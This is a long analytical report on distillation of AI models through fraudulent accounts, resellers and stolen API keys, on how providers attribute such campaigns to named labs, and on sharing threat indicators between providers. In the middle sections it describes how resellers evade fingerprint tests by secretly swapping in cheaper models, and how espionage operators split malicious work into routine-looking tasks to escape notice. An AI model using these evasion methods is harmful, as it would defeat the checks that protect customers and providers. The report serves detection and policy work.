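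Recruiting a thousand human stand-ins costs about a thousand times as much as recruiting one, and finding them takes time. A forgery method that works may be expensive to develop, but it is cheap to repeat until the provider learns to recognize it. A provider that catches forgeries quickly therefore pushes buyers toward human stand-ins, so the cost of a large ring rises with every account.

People who lend their faces may lose much more than they earn. Qian points out that sellers can reuse the same documents and recordings to open bank accounts or apply for loans. The person pictured may then be held responsible for the debts.

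### What buyers receive

A reseller can also lower its prices by delivering something cheaper than it advertises. Zhang and colleagues tested three of the 17 services they studied in depth, covering 24 model offerings. Eleven offerings failed a fingerprint check, which compares a model's answers with those of known models, and three more differed substantially from the official version. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82 percent on a set of medical questions through the official API, but about 37 percent through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues did not test the other 14 services this way, although Qian describes the work as an audit of 17 services.

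In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. For each model, they chose 25 questions that it usually answered correctly and that cheaper models often missed. They asked each reseller every question five times and compared its accuracy with the official API's. Seven of the ten resellers that charged less than the official price gave significantly different results for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. The gap is suggestive, but with so few resellers, one that large could arise by chance about 7 percent of the time.

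The worst low-price reseller correctly answered 41 percent of the Opus questions, while the official API correctly answered all of them. The test doesn't show why. The reseller might have used a cheaper model or added instructions that changed the answers.

A more careful reseller could evade the test. Wu and colleagues simulated one that secretly used GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper relative of Astra, for a quarter of its answers, and the test flagged it in only 4 percent of simulations. Results also changed when the team repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, with seven of 35 combinations of reseller and model gaining or losing a flag.

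Five resellers also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. Customers pay by the token, so a reseller that charges 20 percent of the official price but bills a 1,000-token question as 5,200 tokens charges slightly more for the input than the official API would. Wu and colleagues could check account balances at six services and found that one had charged for the extra tokens. They couldn't tell whether the reseller had added hidden text to the requests or only inflated the count.

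Their sample left out resellers that accept only cryptocurrency or have no English interface, so it may not represent the market Qian describes. Even so, a reseller advertising a 90 percent discount may not be supplying the genuine model, and someone who buys its answers to train a copy may end up copying the wrong model.

Every buyer also risks the reseller reading their prompts. A programmer's prompts may include a company's unpublished code, and the reseller may keep them along with the answers. Several Chinese developers told Qian that these logs are the real source of profit and that cheap access serves to attract customers. Qian couldn't verify whether resellers sell the logs systematically, but datasets of Claude's reasoning do circulate online without a clear origin. Some developers fear fraud or blackmail based on what they have typed.

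### Two thousand dollars or two million

The price of an account adds to the cost of every answer that its controller gets from it:

added cost per exchange = price of one account ÷ exchanges per account

The campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026 involved 16 million exchanges over about 24,000 accounts, or roughly 667 per account. At $1 each, the accounts would have cost $24,000 in total, or 0.15 cents per exchange. If each had needed a $100 verified identity, the total would have been $2.4 million, or 15 cents per exchange.

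Anthropic later alleged a campaign of 28.8 million exchanges over about 25,000 accounts, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Running 29 Million Fake Queries to Clone Claude*. That is an average of about 1,152 exchanges per account, so the same $100 identity would have added only about 8.7 cents per exchange.

| Price of one account | Ten answers from one account | Ten answers from ten accounts | 16 million exchanges, 24,000 accounts | 28.8 million exchanges, 25,000 accounts |
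|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | $10 | $24,000 | $25,000 |
| $30 | $30 | $300 | $720,000 | $750,000 |
| $100 | $100 | $1,000 | $2.4 million | $2.5 million |

The 15 cents that an identity adds to each exchange matters more when the exchange is otherwise cheap. It quadruples the cost of a 5-cent answer but adds only about 8 percent to one that costs nearly $2, like the calls in Google's theft case. A well-funded laboratory might consider even $2.4 million a reasonable price for the training data.

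The controller would also try to get more use out of each expensive account, and verification is much less effective if an account can run unnoticed for months. Usage limits and early bans prevent this, so they make verification more effective. If the provider closed each account after half as many exchanges, the same $100 identity would add 30 cents to the cost of each exchange instead of 15.

Someone who needs only ten answers and gets them all through one account pays $10 an answer for the $100 identity, about 67 times as much as in the February campaigns. But the total is only $100, or $1,000 if they use a separate account for each answer. The cost deters them only if it exceeds what they expect to gain. A person who plans to extort $50,000 from a company is unlikely to give up over $1,000, and someone who wants to hurt people may not care about the cost at all.

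An identity check can still deter this person through fear that investigators will find them. A borrowed identity removes much of that fear, but to get one the person has to find a seller, trust a stranger and risk losing the money. Those obstacles probably stop some amateurs, but not anyone willing to buy a few answers through a reseller, which requires no account with the provider and may cost less than a dollar.

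Restricted models may be harder to get from resellers. The two services whose model lists Okta published offered generally available models such as Claude Opus 4.8, but not Claude Mythos. Two small sellers are weak evidence, but the strictest access tiers also limit the number of users and ban long-lived keys, so resellers have less access to sell.

### What defenders can change

A controller will usually choose the cheapest source of access that meets their needs. If a verified identity costs $100 but stolen access that works just as well costs $10, requiring identification adds at most $10 to the controller's costs. Providers therefore need to make several sources more expensive at once.

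Credits are the easiest to change, because the company that offers them sets the rules. It could release a $100 credit in steps of $10, for example, and require the customer to pay for some use between steps. A reseller who charges 5 to 15 percent of the official price would then get 50 cents to $1.50 for the first step. For larger grants, staff could check how a start-up used its first $5,000 before releasing the rest. But honest start-ups and students would have to wait for credits they might need immediately.

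Providers can respond to stolen keys by detecting them faster and limiting the losses. AWS scans for customers' leaked keys and automatically restricts what those keys can do, and in 2024 it added Bedrock, its service for AI models, to those restrictions, according to Krebs on Security. Speed is essential because attackers can act within minutes. In an intrusion that Sysdig investigated, they went from an exposed key to full control of a cloud account in under ten minutes, according to HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time*. Keys that expire soon are worth less to a thief even if nobody notices the leak, but customers have to build a way to renew them.

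Spending caps limit the damage when other defenses fail. A company that normally spends $500 a day on AI could set a daily cap of $5,000. It would then lose at most $5,000 in a day, compared with the $100,000 that some of Google's victims lost. But the cap may also cut off the company's own customers on an unusually busy day. Kirk recommends caps along with lists of approved internet addresses, which make a copied key useless from anywhere else.

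Okta, which sells passkey software, recommends using passkeys at sign-up. These are login credentials tied to a user's device, and Okta argues that attackers can't produce them in bulk. It says it has never seen a passkey in the sign-up fraud it tracks, but that may only mean that fraudsters have had little reason to use them so far. Lenhard's more general advice is to add friction wherever access is free, because the business depends on getting tokens for almost nothing.

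Much of the burden of these measures falls on honest customers. A five-minute identity check would take a million customers about 83,000 hours in total, worth almost $1.7 million at $20 an hour. If the only effect were to make a ring of 1,000 accounts buy identities for $100 each, the ring would pay $100,000. The check may also deter other rings from forming, but the difference is a reason to ask for documents where other evidence already points to a problem.

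The types of fraud also differ in who loses money. A credit obtained by fraud costs the company that granted it, and a reversed card payment usually costs the seller of the service. When a key is stolen, the bill goes first to the customer, so the provider has less to gain from stopping the theft unless it forgives the charge. A sensible default spending cap would shift more of the work of stopping theft to the provider, which can see a sudden jump in use before the customer opens a bill.

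### Prices as a test of verification

The most useful figure would be the difference in price between two otherwise similar accounts, only one of which has passed the identity check. If sellers ask $12 for the verified account and $2 for the other, the check costs a controller about $10, however much trouble it causes everybody else. A difference that stayed near $100 for a year would be good evidence that verified accounts are scarce. If the difference rose to $100 and fell back to $10 within two months, suppliers would probably have found a cheaper way to pass the check.

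An analyst could also compare account prices at two providers, only one of which introduces a check. A price rise at that provider alone would suggest that the check caused it, whereas a rise at both might come from higher demand or a shortage of phone numbers. The number of accounts sold also matters, because if sales collapse while prices stay the same, customers may have moved to another model.

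An account's real price depends on how long it lasts. A $40 account that lasts two days costs more per day than a $100 account that lasts a month. The analyst therefore needs to make test purchases, with legal advice and preferably the provider's cooperation, to find out whether the accounts work and when they stop working.

Resellers' token prices are a poor measure of what an account costs. If accounts become more expensive, a reseller can cover the difference by using a cheaper model for some requests, billing for extra tokens or selling its logs, without changing its advertised price. Tests like those of Wu and colleagues could correct for part of this. If a reseller charges 10 percent of the official price but only half of its answers come from the right model, each genuine answer costs 20 percent of the official price.

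Anthropic began asking selected users for identification in April 2026. Qian and Okta both found steep discounts on Claude afterwards, so the check had not closed the market. The available prices don't show whether it made access more expensive, because neither source gives comparable prices from before April, and at least one of the resellers claimed to get its access through AWS accounts, which need not go through Anthropic's own sign-up. Sellers' delivery times could provide some of the missing evidence. If a seller can supply one verified account the same day but needs three months for a thousand, the check limits large distillation campaigns more than the price of a single account suggests.

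## How far a provider can say who is behind the accounts

When someone uses a stolen key, a reseller or a borrowed passport, the provider has another person's name on file. The provider can still close the account, but AI companies have also begun to publicly name a rival laboratory, a criminal group or a government as responsible. This is called attribution, and it means naming the controller behind linked accounts or the organization behind the controller. A mistaken attribution can damage a company's reputation or lead governments to punish it, which is more serious than a customer losing some access through a mistaken ban.

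### From linked accounts to a named organization

An accusation such as "this laboratory copied our model through thousands of accounts" combines four claims, each harder to support than the last:

| Claim | Evidence for it | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination: the accounts act together | Requests that start, stop and change subject at the same time | A popular tool, or a class doing one exercise |
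| Common control: one controller runs them | Shared cards and servers, or traffic that moves to new accounts when old ones close | A reseller with many unrelated customers |
| Identity: the controller is a particular person or firm | Logins from a company's own network, or names and internal documents in the requests | A stolen key, copied code, or prompts that somebody else forwarded |
| Direction: an organization or state ordered the activity | Instructions, budgets and payments, or use of the answers in an official product | Employees acting without permission |

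Each additional claim makes an accusation less certain. An analyst who is 90 percent sure of each of four claims, assuming the previous ones are true, should be only about 66 percent sure of the whole accusation (0.9⁴).

A prompt can sometimes supply evidence that account records can't. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a researcher who used Claude to redesign toxins and to help write quarterly progress reports for a national research program. Such reports are good evidence that a government supported the work, but they don't show that it told the researcher to evade Anthropic's regional restrictions.

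### The three campaigns of February 2026

In its distillation disclosure of February 23, 2026, Anthropic attributed the 16 million exchanges and roughly 24,000 accounts to three Chinese laboratories. It expressed "high confidence" in each attribution, citing internet addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, other companies that had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

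| Laboratory | Exchanges | Evidence specific to the case |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronized traffic, shared payment methods, and metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

The DeepSeek evidence covers the first three claims. Synchronized traffic indicates coordination, and the shared payment methods suggest common control. Some prompts were requests for Claude to give censorship-safe answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders. That fits a developer preparing a model for the Chinese market, but it would fit many Chinese developers equally well. The metadata was the main evidence pointing to DeepSeek in particular.

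DeepSeek accounted for 150,000 requests, less than 1 percent of the total. A few employees with a script could have sent that many without asking their managers, so the evidence that particular researchers were involved is stronger than the evidence that the company ordered the requests.

For Moonshot, the match with staff profiles could be strong evidence of identity, depending on which metadata matched. If an engineer publishes a program with her username in its default settings, everyone who runs it may send her name to the provider. Copied code would be a less likely explanation if the requests carried several employees' names and came from different programs. Anthropic did not publish the details outsiders would need to judge this.

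The timing of MiniMax's campaign is useful mainly as support for other evidence, and Anthropic used it that way. If ten laboratories each released a model every 13 weeks on unrelated schedules, a campaign that ended at a random time would have about a 15 percent chance of ending in the two weeks before a particular laboratory's release, and an 81 percent chance of doing so for at least one of the ten. An analyst who started with the timing would therefore usually find a laboratory that fit.

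Anthropic also observed MiniMax redirecting nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. This suggests an attentive operator who wanted the newest capabilities. But a reseller's ordinary customers might also switch quickly, so the switch is weaker evidence that MiniMax in particular was behind the accounts.

The proxy network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic did not say whether these accounts were among the 24,000. If they were, about five in six of the 24,000 belonged to a network that also served other customers. The count would then reflect the network's size more than the laboratories' own operations. The figure of 16 million exchanges would depend on how Anthropic separated the laboratories' requests from those of other customers, which it did not explain.

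The announcement also lacked account lists, internet addresses, dates for the campaigns and any estimate of how often such attributions are wrong. Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud companies and authorities, so the public has to rely on those recipients' judgment. Anthropic still gave more detail than OpenAI had when it accused DeepSeek, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*.

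Secrecy makes it harder for other operators to adapt, but Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and used the announcement to argue for export controls on AI chips. These interests do not make the attribution wrong, but they are reasons to want someone else to check it.

### What the accused companies answered

CNN asked all three laboratories for comment, and its article contained no reply from any of them. Liu (2026) reported in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* that DeepSeek had also not commented publicly on OpenAI's earlier allegations. Silence is poor evidence, since a company may stay quiet on legal advice whether or not the accusation is true.

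Moonshot responded in July, after it released its Kimi K3 model. Its business head, Huang Zhenxin, denied that K3 came from distillation and credited three techniques developed in-house: a new training optimizer, a form of attention suited to very long tasks, and a better way of passing information between the model's layers. The Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網 reported the denial in *Kimi K3遭控蒸餾Claude 月之暗面：性能源自三大自研技術*. These techniques could explain much of K3's performance even if Moonshot had also trained it on Claude's answers, so the denial doesn't settle who ran the accounts.

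The next day, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, who replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, because Fable became public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15. The short interval makes it unlikely that Fable shaped most of K3's training, but it doesn't rule out a late round of training on Fable's answers or earlier training on answers from older Claude models.

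Anthropic's September report gives the Fable claim little support. Only one of the distillation cases in it involved Fable or the more restricted Mythos class. Anthropic says a different laboratory, Zhipu, tried to use Fable and gave up. Anthropic counted Moonshot's requests over one ten-day period, and the vast majority went to Opus, an older line of models. The US government may have other evidence, but an accusation against the right company can still be wrong about which model the company copied.

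According to Shen, several AI experts called the US accusations "political" or "reckless" and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. That argument concerns whether distillation is theft, not who sent the requests. The experts also complained that officials had offered no evidence, which bears more directly on attribution.

Chinese officials have rejected the accusations. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian attributed China's progress to "self-reliance", according to Gokce (2026) in *China says AI progress driven by ‘self-reliance’*. The Commerce Ministry called the US claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. Neither reply addressed specific accounts or metadata.

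In June, in a letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic accused "operators affiliated with" Alibaba of distillation. Chen and Zhang (2026) got no response from Alibaba before publishing *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, a report for the state-owned Global Times. They quoted Tian Feng, who attributed the accusation to American anxiety about losing technological dominance. Tian used to lead a research institute at SenseTime, a company Anthropic also accused three months later.

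### Seven laboratories and their shared suppliers

The September accusations covered seven laboratories. For five of them, Anthropic gave counts over different periods, so the daily averages are easier to compare than the totals:

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
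| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

DeepSeek's daily average was more than three times Moonshot's, although its total was smaller. The shorter periods may have been unusually busy, so annual estimates based on them would be unreliable.

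Alibaba's case shows how evidence of common control can mislead. Its traffic first came through a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts. When Anthropic banned those, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool, which suggests that the same party was sending it. But some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An analyst who treated every account in that pool as Alibaba's would have wrongly attributed those requests to Alibaba. The proxy service ran the accounts, and the three companies were its customers.

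The prompts could also mislead a provider about who opened an account. Anthropic concluded that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and saved answers for training. One forwarded request, from a contractor or employee of a Russian defense agency who thought he was using DeepSeek, contained live credentials for a Russian government database. A provider that went only by the contents might have concluded that the agency had opened the account.

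If Anthropic is right about the forwarding, it strengthens the case that the companies themselves were responsible. A junior researcher can send prompts from a private account, but redirecting customers' traffic requires control of the company's service. DeepSeek's system, for example, looked for customers who used certain outside coding tools, then forwarded some of their requests to Claude. Employees could still have set this up without senior approval, but it would be harder to hide than a script on one person's computer.

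The public case against MiniMax is weaker. Anthropic says MiniMax built a reselling service through a shell company with no obvious links to it. The service sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but offers no Chinese models, including MiniMax's own, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that MiniMax created the service to collect training data. If MiniMax owns the service, that is a reasonable guess about its purpose, but the lack of Chinese models is hardly evidence of ownership. An independent reseller might also leave them out because its customers can already get them elsewhere. Anthropic did not explain what connected the shell company to MiniMax.

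A laboratory that gets a model's outputs from someone else may not appear in the provider's account records at all. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Even a perfect investigation of the accounts used for those conversations would lead only to the customers who wrote the prompts and the intermediary who saved them.

### What the US agencies claimed about Beijing

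On September 8, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) named six companies in a joint advisory on distillation and listed the American models each had targeted. DeepSeek, for instance, allegedly used Grok 4, four versions of Claude, two of Gemini and five of ChatGPT, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

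The advisory supports Anthropic's attributions to the extent that the agencies had separate evidence. Its list covers models from four companies, so the agencies presumably did not rely on Anthropic alone. But Anthropic had already been sharing indicators with the authorities, and the advisory would not confirm Anthropic's findings if it only repeated them.

The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not claim that the government directed them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* distinguishes this awareness from government control. CyberScoop describes the practice as tacitly encouraged by Beijing. Intelligence agencies may have sources that an AI company lacks, such as intercepted messages or informants. If they say only that awareness was likely, a company with access to account logs should be even more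 cautious about claiming direction.

According to The Hacker News, Reuters reported in August 2026 that Chinese military researchers had used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train domestic systems for defense. Even if the report is right about who benefited from the models' answers, neither provider can tell from it which accounts to close, because the researchers might have used a reseller or obtained transcripts from somebody else.

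### Espionage, influence and unnamed copiers

Cyber-espionage gives investigators more to compare than distillation does, because the attackers leave traces on their victims' computers. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it labeled GTG-1002 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers divided the work into tasks that looked like routine security testing, so investigators had to combine evidence from many sessions to recognize a single operation and identify its targets. The combined evidence strongly supports the conclusion that the sessions were coordinated, and the choice of targets can suggest whose interests the operation served. It can't show on its own that a particular government ordered the operation, and Anthropic later referred to a "suspected" state-sponsored campaign.

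In its 2026 case GTG-20006, Anthropic described an actor that used Claude to build phishing sites and rewrite malware whenever security products detected it. The actor's targets included more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and it showed a recurring interest in military drones. One operator was a Russian speaker. Anthropic called its attribution "consistent with" public reporting that linked the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments tie to Russian intelligence.

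Outsiders can check some of this evidence, because Anthropic named the malware and Microsoft had separately published a report on the same method of attacking guests through hotel Wi-Fi. Victims and security companies can compare their own records with Anthropic's account. But "consistent with" is a modest claim, because a contractor or an allied group might choose the same targets.

Investigators used to treat a sophisticated operation as a sign of a well-funded team, often a state. Anthropic no longer considers sophistication a dependable sign of who is responsible. It reports that, with AI, individuals and small criminal groups now run campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

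Users sometimes reveal who they are. The ChatGPT user whom OpenAI associated with Chinese law enforcement, for example, asked for help with status reports. Such internal reports are unusually direct evidence because they may describe both the work and the organization paying for it, although the author could exaggerate. On distillation, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had evaded its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Further evidence would be needed to show that the company ordered them to do so.

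A provider can act against misuse without naming who is behind it. Early in 2026, Google's threat intelligence group disclosed that it had disrupted attempts to copy Gemini's reasoning through more than 100,000 prompts. The Hacker News, which reported the case, named no company behind the attempts. A provider needs the attacker's name only for steps beyond blocking the campaign, such as a lawsuit, a warning to a government or a ban on a whole company.

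### When the records lead to the wrong person

Hiring many more investigators would not solve some of these problems, because someone else, such as a reseller, holds the missing information. Anthropic traced one grant application for research on live orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, to an account shared by more than a dozen unrelated customers. The account had a randomly generated e-mail address and connected through proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used, which helped to identify it as part of a reselling operation. The application described a state-associated laboratory, but naming that laboratory as the account's controller would have wrongly attributed the other customers' requests to it.

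A stolen API key belongs to a customer who appears trustworthy. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion group used one such key for about three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain. The account billed for those attacks belonged to a victim of an earlier break-in. A provider may detect the theft from a sudden change of location, software or subject, but that only shows that the customer probably didn't send the requests, not who did.

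A cloud company, or a third-party service that routes requests among several models, may also hold the identifying records. The US advisory covered in Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) describes accused companies using cloud platforms and such services to obscure information about users. A developer can ask the cloud company or routing service for its records, but it may have deleted them or be unable to share them without legal authority.

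Published cases also can't show how much misuse goes unnoticed. Controllers who put their own names in the metadata are easier to identify than those who don't, so the known cases probably overrepresent careless controllers. What a provider finds also depends on where it looks. Anthropic once searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The search couldn't show how many similar efforts there were at institutions Anthropic didn't examine.

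Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and seeing how many appear both times. The same method gives a rough estimate of how many laboratories distill American models:

estimated total = (number on list A × number on list B) ÷ number on both

Anthropic's September report covers seven laboratories and the US advisory names six, with five on both lists. The estimated total is 7 × 6 ÷ 5 = 8.4, barely more than the eight different names on the combined lists. This estimate is probably too low, so it is not good evidence that investigators have found nearly every laboratory. The method requires the lists to be independent, and they probably are not, because Anthropic shares information with the authorities. A laboratory careful enough to stay off one list is also more likely to stay off the other.

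### How outsiders could test an attribution

A model trained on Claude's answers may show signs of it. After Moonshot released K3, a screenshot circulated in which the model identified itself as Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, then analyzed K3's responses statistically and found that it identified itself as Claude in a notable share of them, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Anyone with access to the model can repeat such a test without the accuser's private records.

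The test can show that K3 probably learned from text written by Claude, but that text might have come from public websites, purchased transcripts or Moonshot's own accounts. Comparing K3 with other recent models would help show how much the result means. If models from companies that nobody suspects called themselves Claude just as often, the result would be weak evidence of a campaign. Even an unusually high rate would not link K3 to particular accounts.

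A provider could link suspected accounts to a company's model by marking its answers. It could choose 20 questions that each have two equally good answers, and flip a coin for each question to decide which answer the accounts receive. Before the accused company releases its next model, the provider would give a sealed copy of the choices to an independent auditor, who would later ask that model the same questions. Because the coin flips were random, a model that never learned from those answers should match about ten of the choices, whichever answers it tends to give. It would match 18 or more in only about one in 5,000 tests.

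The provider would probably have to repeat each choice in many answers for training to preserve it. A positive result would show that answers given to those accounts reached the company's training data, though the company might have bought them from a reseller. A negative result would prove little, since the company could have filtered out or paraphrased the marked answers.

The US agencies suggested that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that legitimate customers who were wrongly suspected would unknowingly get worse answers. Marking with two equally good answers also avoids this problem, because the answers only have to differ.

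An auditor with access to the logs could test the provider's judgment. The provider would prepare, say, 50 groups of accounts whose controllers it knows for certain, remove the names and billing details, and mix in some resellers. Analysts who had not worked on those cases would try to identify each controller and state their confidence. If they were wrong in four of 40 high-confidence answers, the auditor would know that such answers were right 90 percent of the time on that test. Real attackers may be harder to identify than the known groups, so the figure could be too favorable, but it would give the companies Anthropic accused an error rate to dispute, which they currently lack.

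Evidence of who gave the orders is usually inside the accused organization. Payments to a reseller, instructions to staff and records of the training data could show whether a campaign was company policy or the work of a few employees. A company that believes it is innocent could let an independent auditor examine this evidence without making its trade secrets public, and in a lawsuit a court might order the company to disclose the records. To support a claim about a government, investigators would need comparable records of official instructions or funding. An AI provider is unlikely to have those unless an official includes them in a prompt.

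## Whether providers must pool what they know

A company that closes an account can't stop the account's owner from opening another with a competitor. A controller can also use several companies' models from the start, so that each company sees only part of the activity. Anthropic concluded from the distillation campaigns it reported in February 2026 that "no company can solve this alone". Skeptics of pooling fear that one company's mistakes would spread to the others, and that competitors would have a new excuse to coordinate.

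### What a provider misses by working alone

A provider can do a lot without help from other providers. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. But a provider that closes accounts sees only that the traffic has stopped on its own service, and the operator may have moved to another one.

Suppose each of five providers bans a user after ten harmful requests. A person who uses each provider in turn can make fifty. If the first provider warns the others and they recognize the person, the total drops to about ten. They can recognize the person only by something that stays the same across providers, such as a payment card, a device or a passport.

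Distillation campaigns already span several companies. The US advisory of September 2026 accused DeepSeek of using models from four American companies. Dividing a campaign among providers makes it much harder to detect, because its statistical effect on a provider's traffic is roughly proportional to the square of its share of that traffic. By Khilar's formula, a provider might detect an undivided campaign in about nine weeks. If the operator divides it evenly among four providers of the same size, the effect on each is one sixteenth as large, and each needs about 147 weeks. If the four add up their weekly evidence, they need about 37 weeks. Each company would need to share only one number a week and no prompts.

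Pooling helps less when a task needs four answers. In the baking contest, the controller could send each question to a different company. If the companies combined all their prompts, they would have all four questions, but four innocent bakers could still have sent them. The proof by Sun and colleagues applies to a combined log as much as to a single company's. Pooling therefore helps much more when it adds evidence that accounts belong together than when it only adds prompts.

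### The Frontier Model Forum's exchange

Most of the publicly known information sharing between AI companies happens through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta are also members. All the members signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025, according to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

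The forum's issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, limits the exchange to three kinds of information. Members may share weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or manipulate it; and signs that a model has dangerous capabilities, for example in biology or hacking. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, which include improving detection systems and profiling threat actors. A fraudulent network of accounts fits the second category, but an ordinary user banned for running scams doesn't clearly fit any.

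The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026, its members had exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. The forum planned to try sharing with non-member companies, starting with other developers of advanced models. In April, the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the forum to detect distillation. OpenAI confirmed taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the forum declined to comment. Anthropic says it also passes technical indicators to cloud providers and authorities.

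The Future of Life Institute, which assesses AI companies' safety practices, wrote in November 2025 that details of how members used the agreement were unclear. The forum has since explained more about the rules. It also reports "concrete safety and security improvements", but its February and May 2026 publications don't include the number of indicators members exchanged or accounts they found as a result.

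### What an indicator can carry

An indicator is a trace that another company can look for in its own records. The forum gives only broad examples, such as potential threat actors and methods of attack. Judging by the traces that providers use to link accounts, indicators could take these forms:

| Indicator | What a second provider could do with it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Internet address | Search its recent logs | Unrelated customers may use the same address |
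| Scrambled card number or e-mail address | Compare it with its own customers' details, scrambled in the same way | A match reveals that somebody uses both companies |
| Prompt template | Search for similar requests | It may contain confidential text, and the provider needs stored prompts |
| Description of a technique | Build a detector | It doesn't point to particular accounts |
| Name of a suspected controller | Check applicants and company owners | The attribution may be wrong |

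When an account matches data shared by another provider, the match justifies further investigation but doesn't prove misuse. Suppose Provider A shares the addresses that a banned ring used, and Provider B finds 2,000 accounts that have used them. If 150 belong to the ring, banning all 2,000 would be wrong more than nine times out of ten. Suppose A also shares a prompt template that 60 percent of the ring's accounts use but only 1 percent of the others do. About 90 of the ring's accounts and 18 or 19 innocent ones would match both the addresses and the template, so about 83 percent of the matches would be right. B has to measure the 1 percent rate in its own traffic, since a template that is rare at A may be common at B.

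Scrambling protects some details better than others. The older type of internet address has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so a recipient could scramble every one and see which result matches the one it was sent. Also, if the recipient deletes ordinary prompts after 30 days, a prompt template shared after an eight-week investigation may arrive too late to find the early requests.

Competition law discourages companies from sharing commercial details. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that cooperation on cybersecurity was unlikely to violate antitrust law. According to *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a policy brief from the national security think tank FDD, that opinion did not cover sharing information that reveals important business details or affects prices. A full report on a distillation campaign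 might show what a large customer bought and at what discount. A provider can usually remove those facts without making the indicators of misuse less useful.

A joint ban is much more suspect under antitrust law than sharing information. When one company passes on an address, each recipient still decides for itself what to do, whereas six competitors that agree to refuse the same customer have made that decision together.

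### The comparison with banks

US banks must identify their customers. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act also lets financial institutions share information with each other about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing without liability, provided they notify the Treasury and keep the information secure. AI companies have no equivalent combination of duty and legal protection.

Banks also have an advantage over AI providers because a suspicious transfer identifies the receiving bank, so the sending bank knows whom to ask. An AI provider's records don't show which competitor a banned customer went to next, so the provider has to send its indicators to all of them.

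Weak matching is already a problem for the shared lists that banks and other companies use. Nearly all matches with sanctions lists are false, according to Persona's chief executive. But those lists rely on names, which identify people less precisely than cards or devices do.

A provider could measure what sharing adds by randomly choosing half of the indicators it receives and waiting two weeks before using them. If it found most of the accounts they point to on its own in that time, sharing would add little. The test should exclude urgent threats, so the result would apply mainly to slower misuse like distillation.

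### Whether antitrust law is the obstacle

Several groups argue that legal uncertainty keeps companies from sharing more. According to CEI, a free-market think tank, the antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors at the end of the Biden administration and offered no replacement. CEI wants explicit protection for work on AI safety. Schnabel and Crane (2026) make a similar case for legislation in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. The forum's director told a House subcommittee that companies need clear guidance on what antitrust and export control law lets them share, especially about distillation (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

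In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. According to a summary from Senator Schiff's office, current law protects the sharing of information about cyber threats but not about AI threats. The bill would give developers an affirmative defense, so a company could still be sued but would win if it proved it had met the bill's conditions. These include written notice to the Justice Department and limits on how companies use the information, according to PRIA's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a third-party summary.

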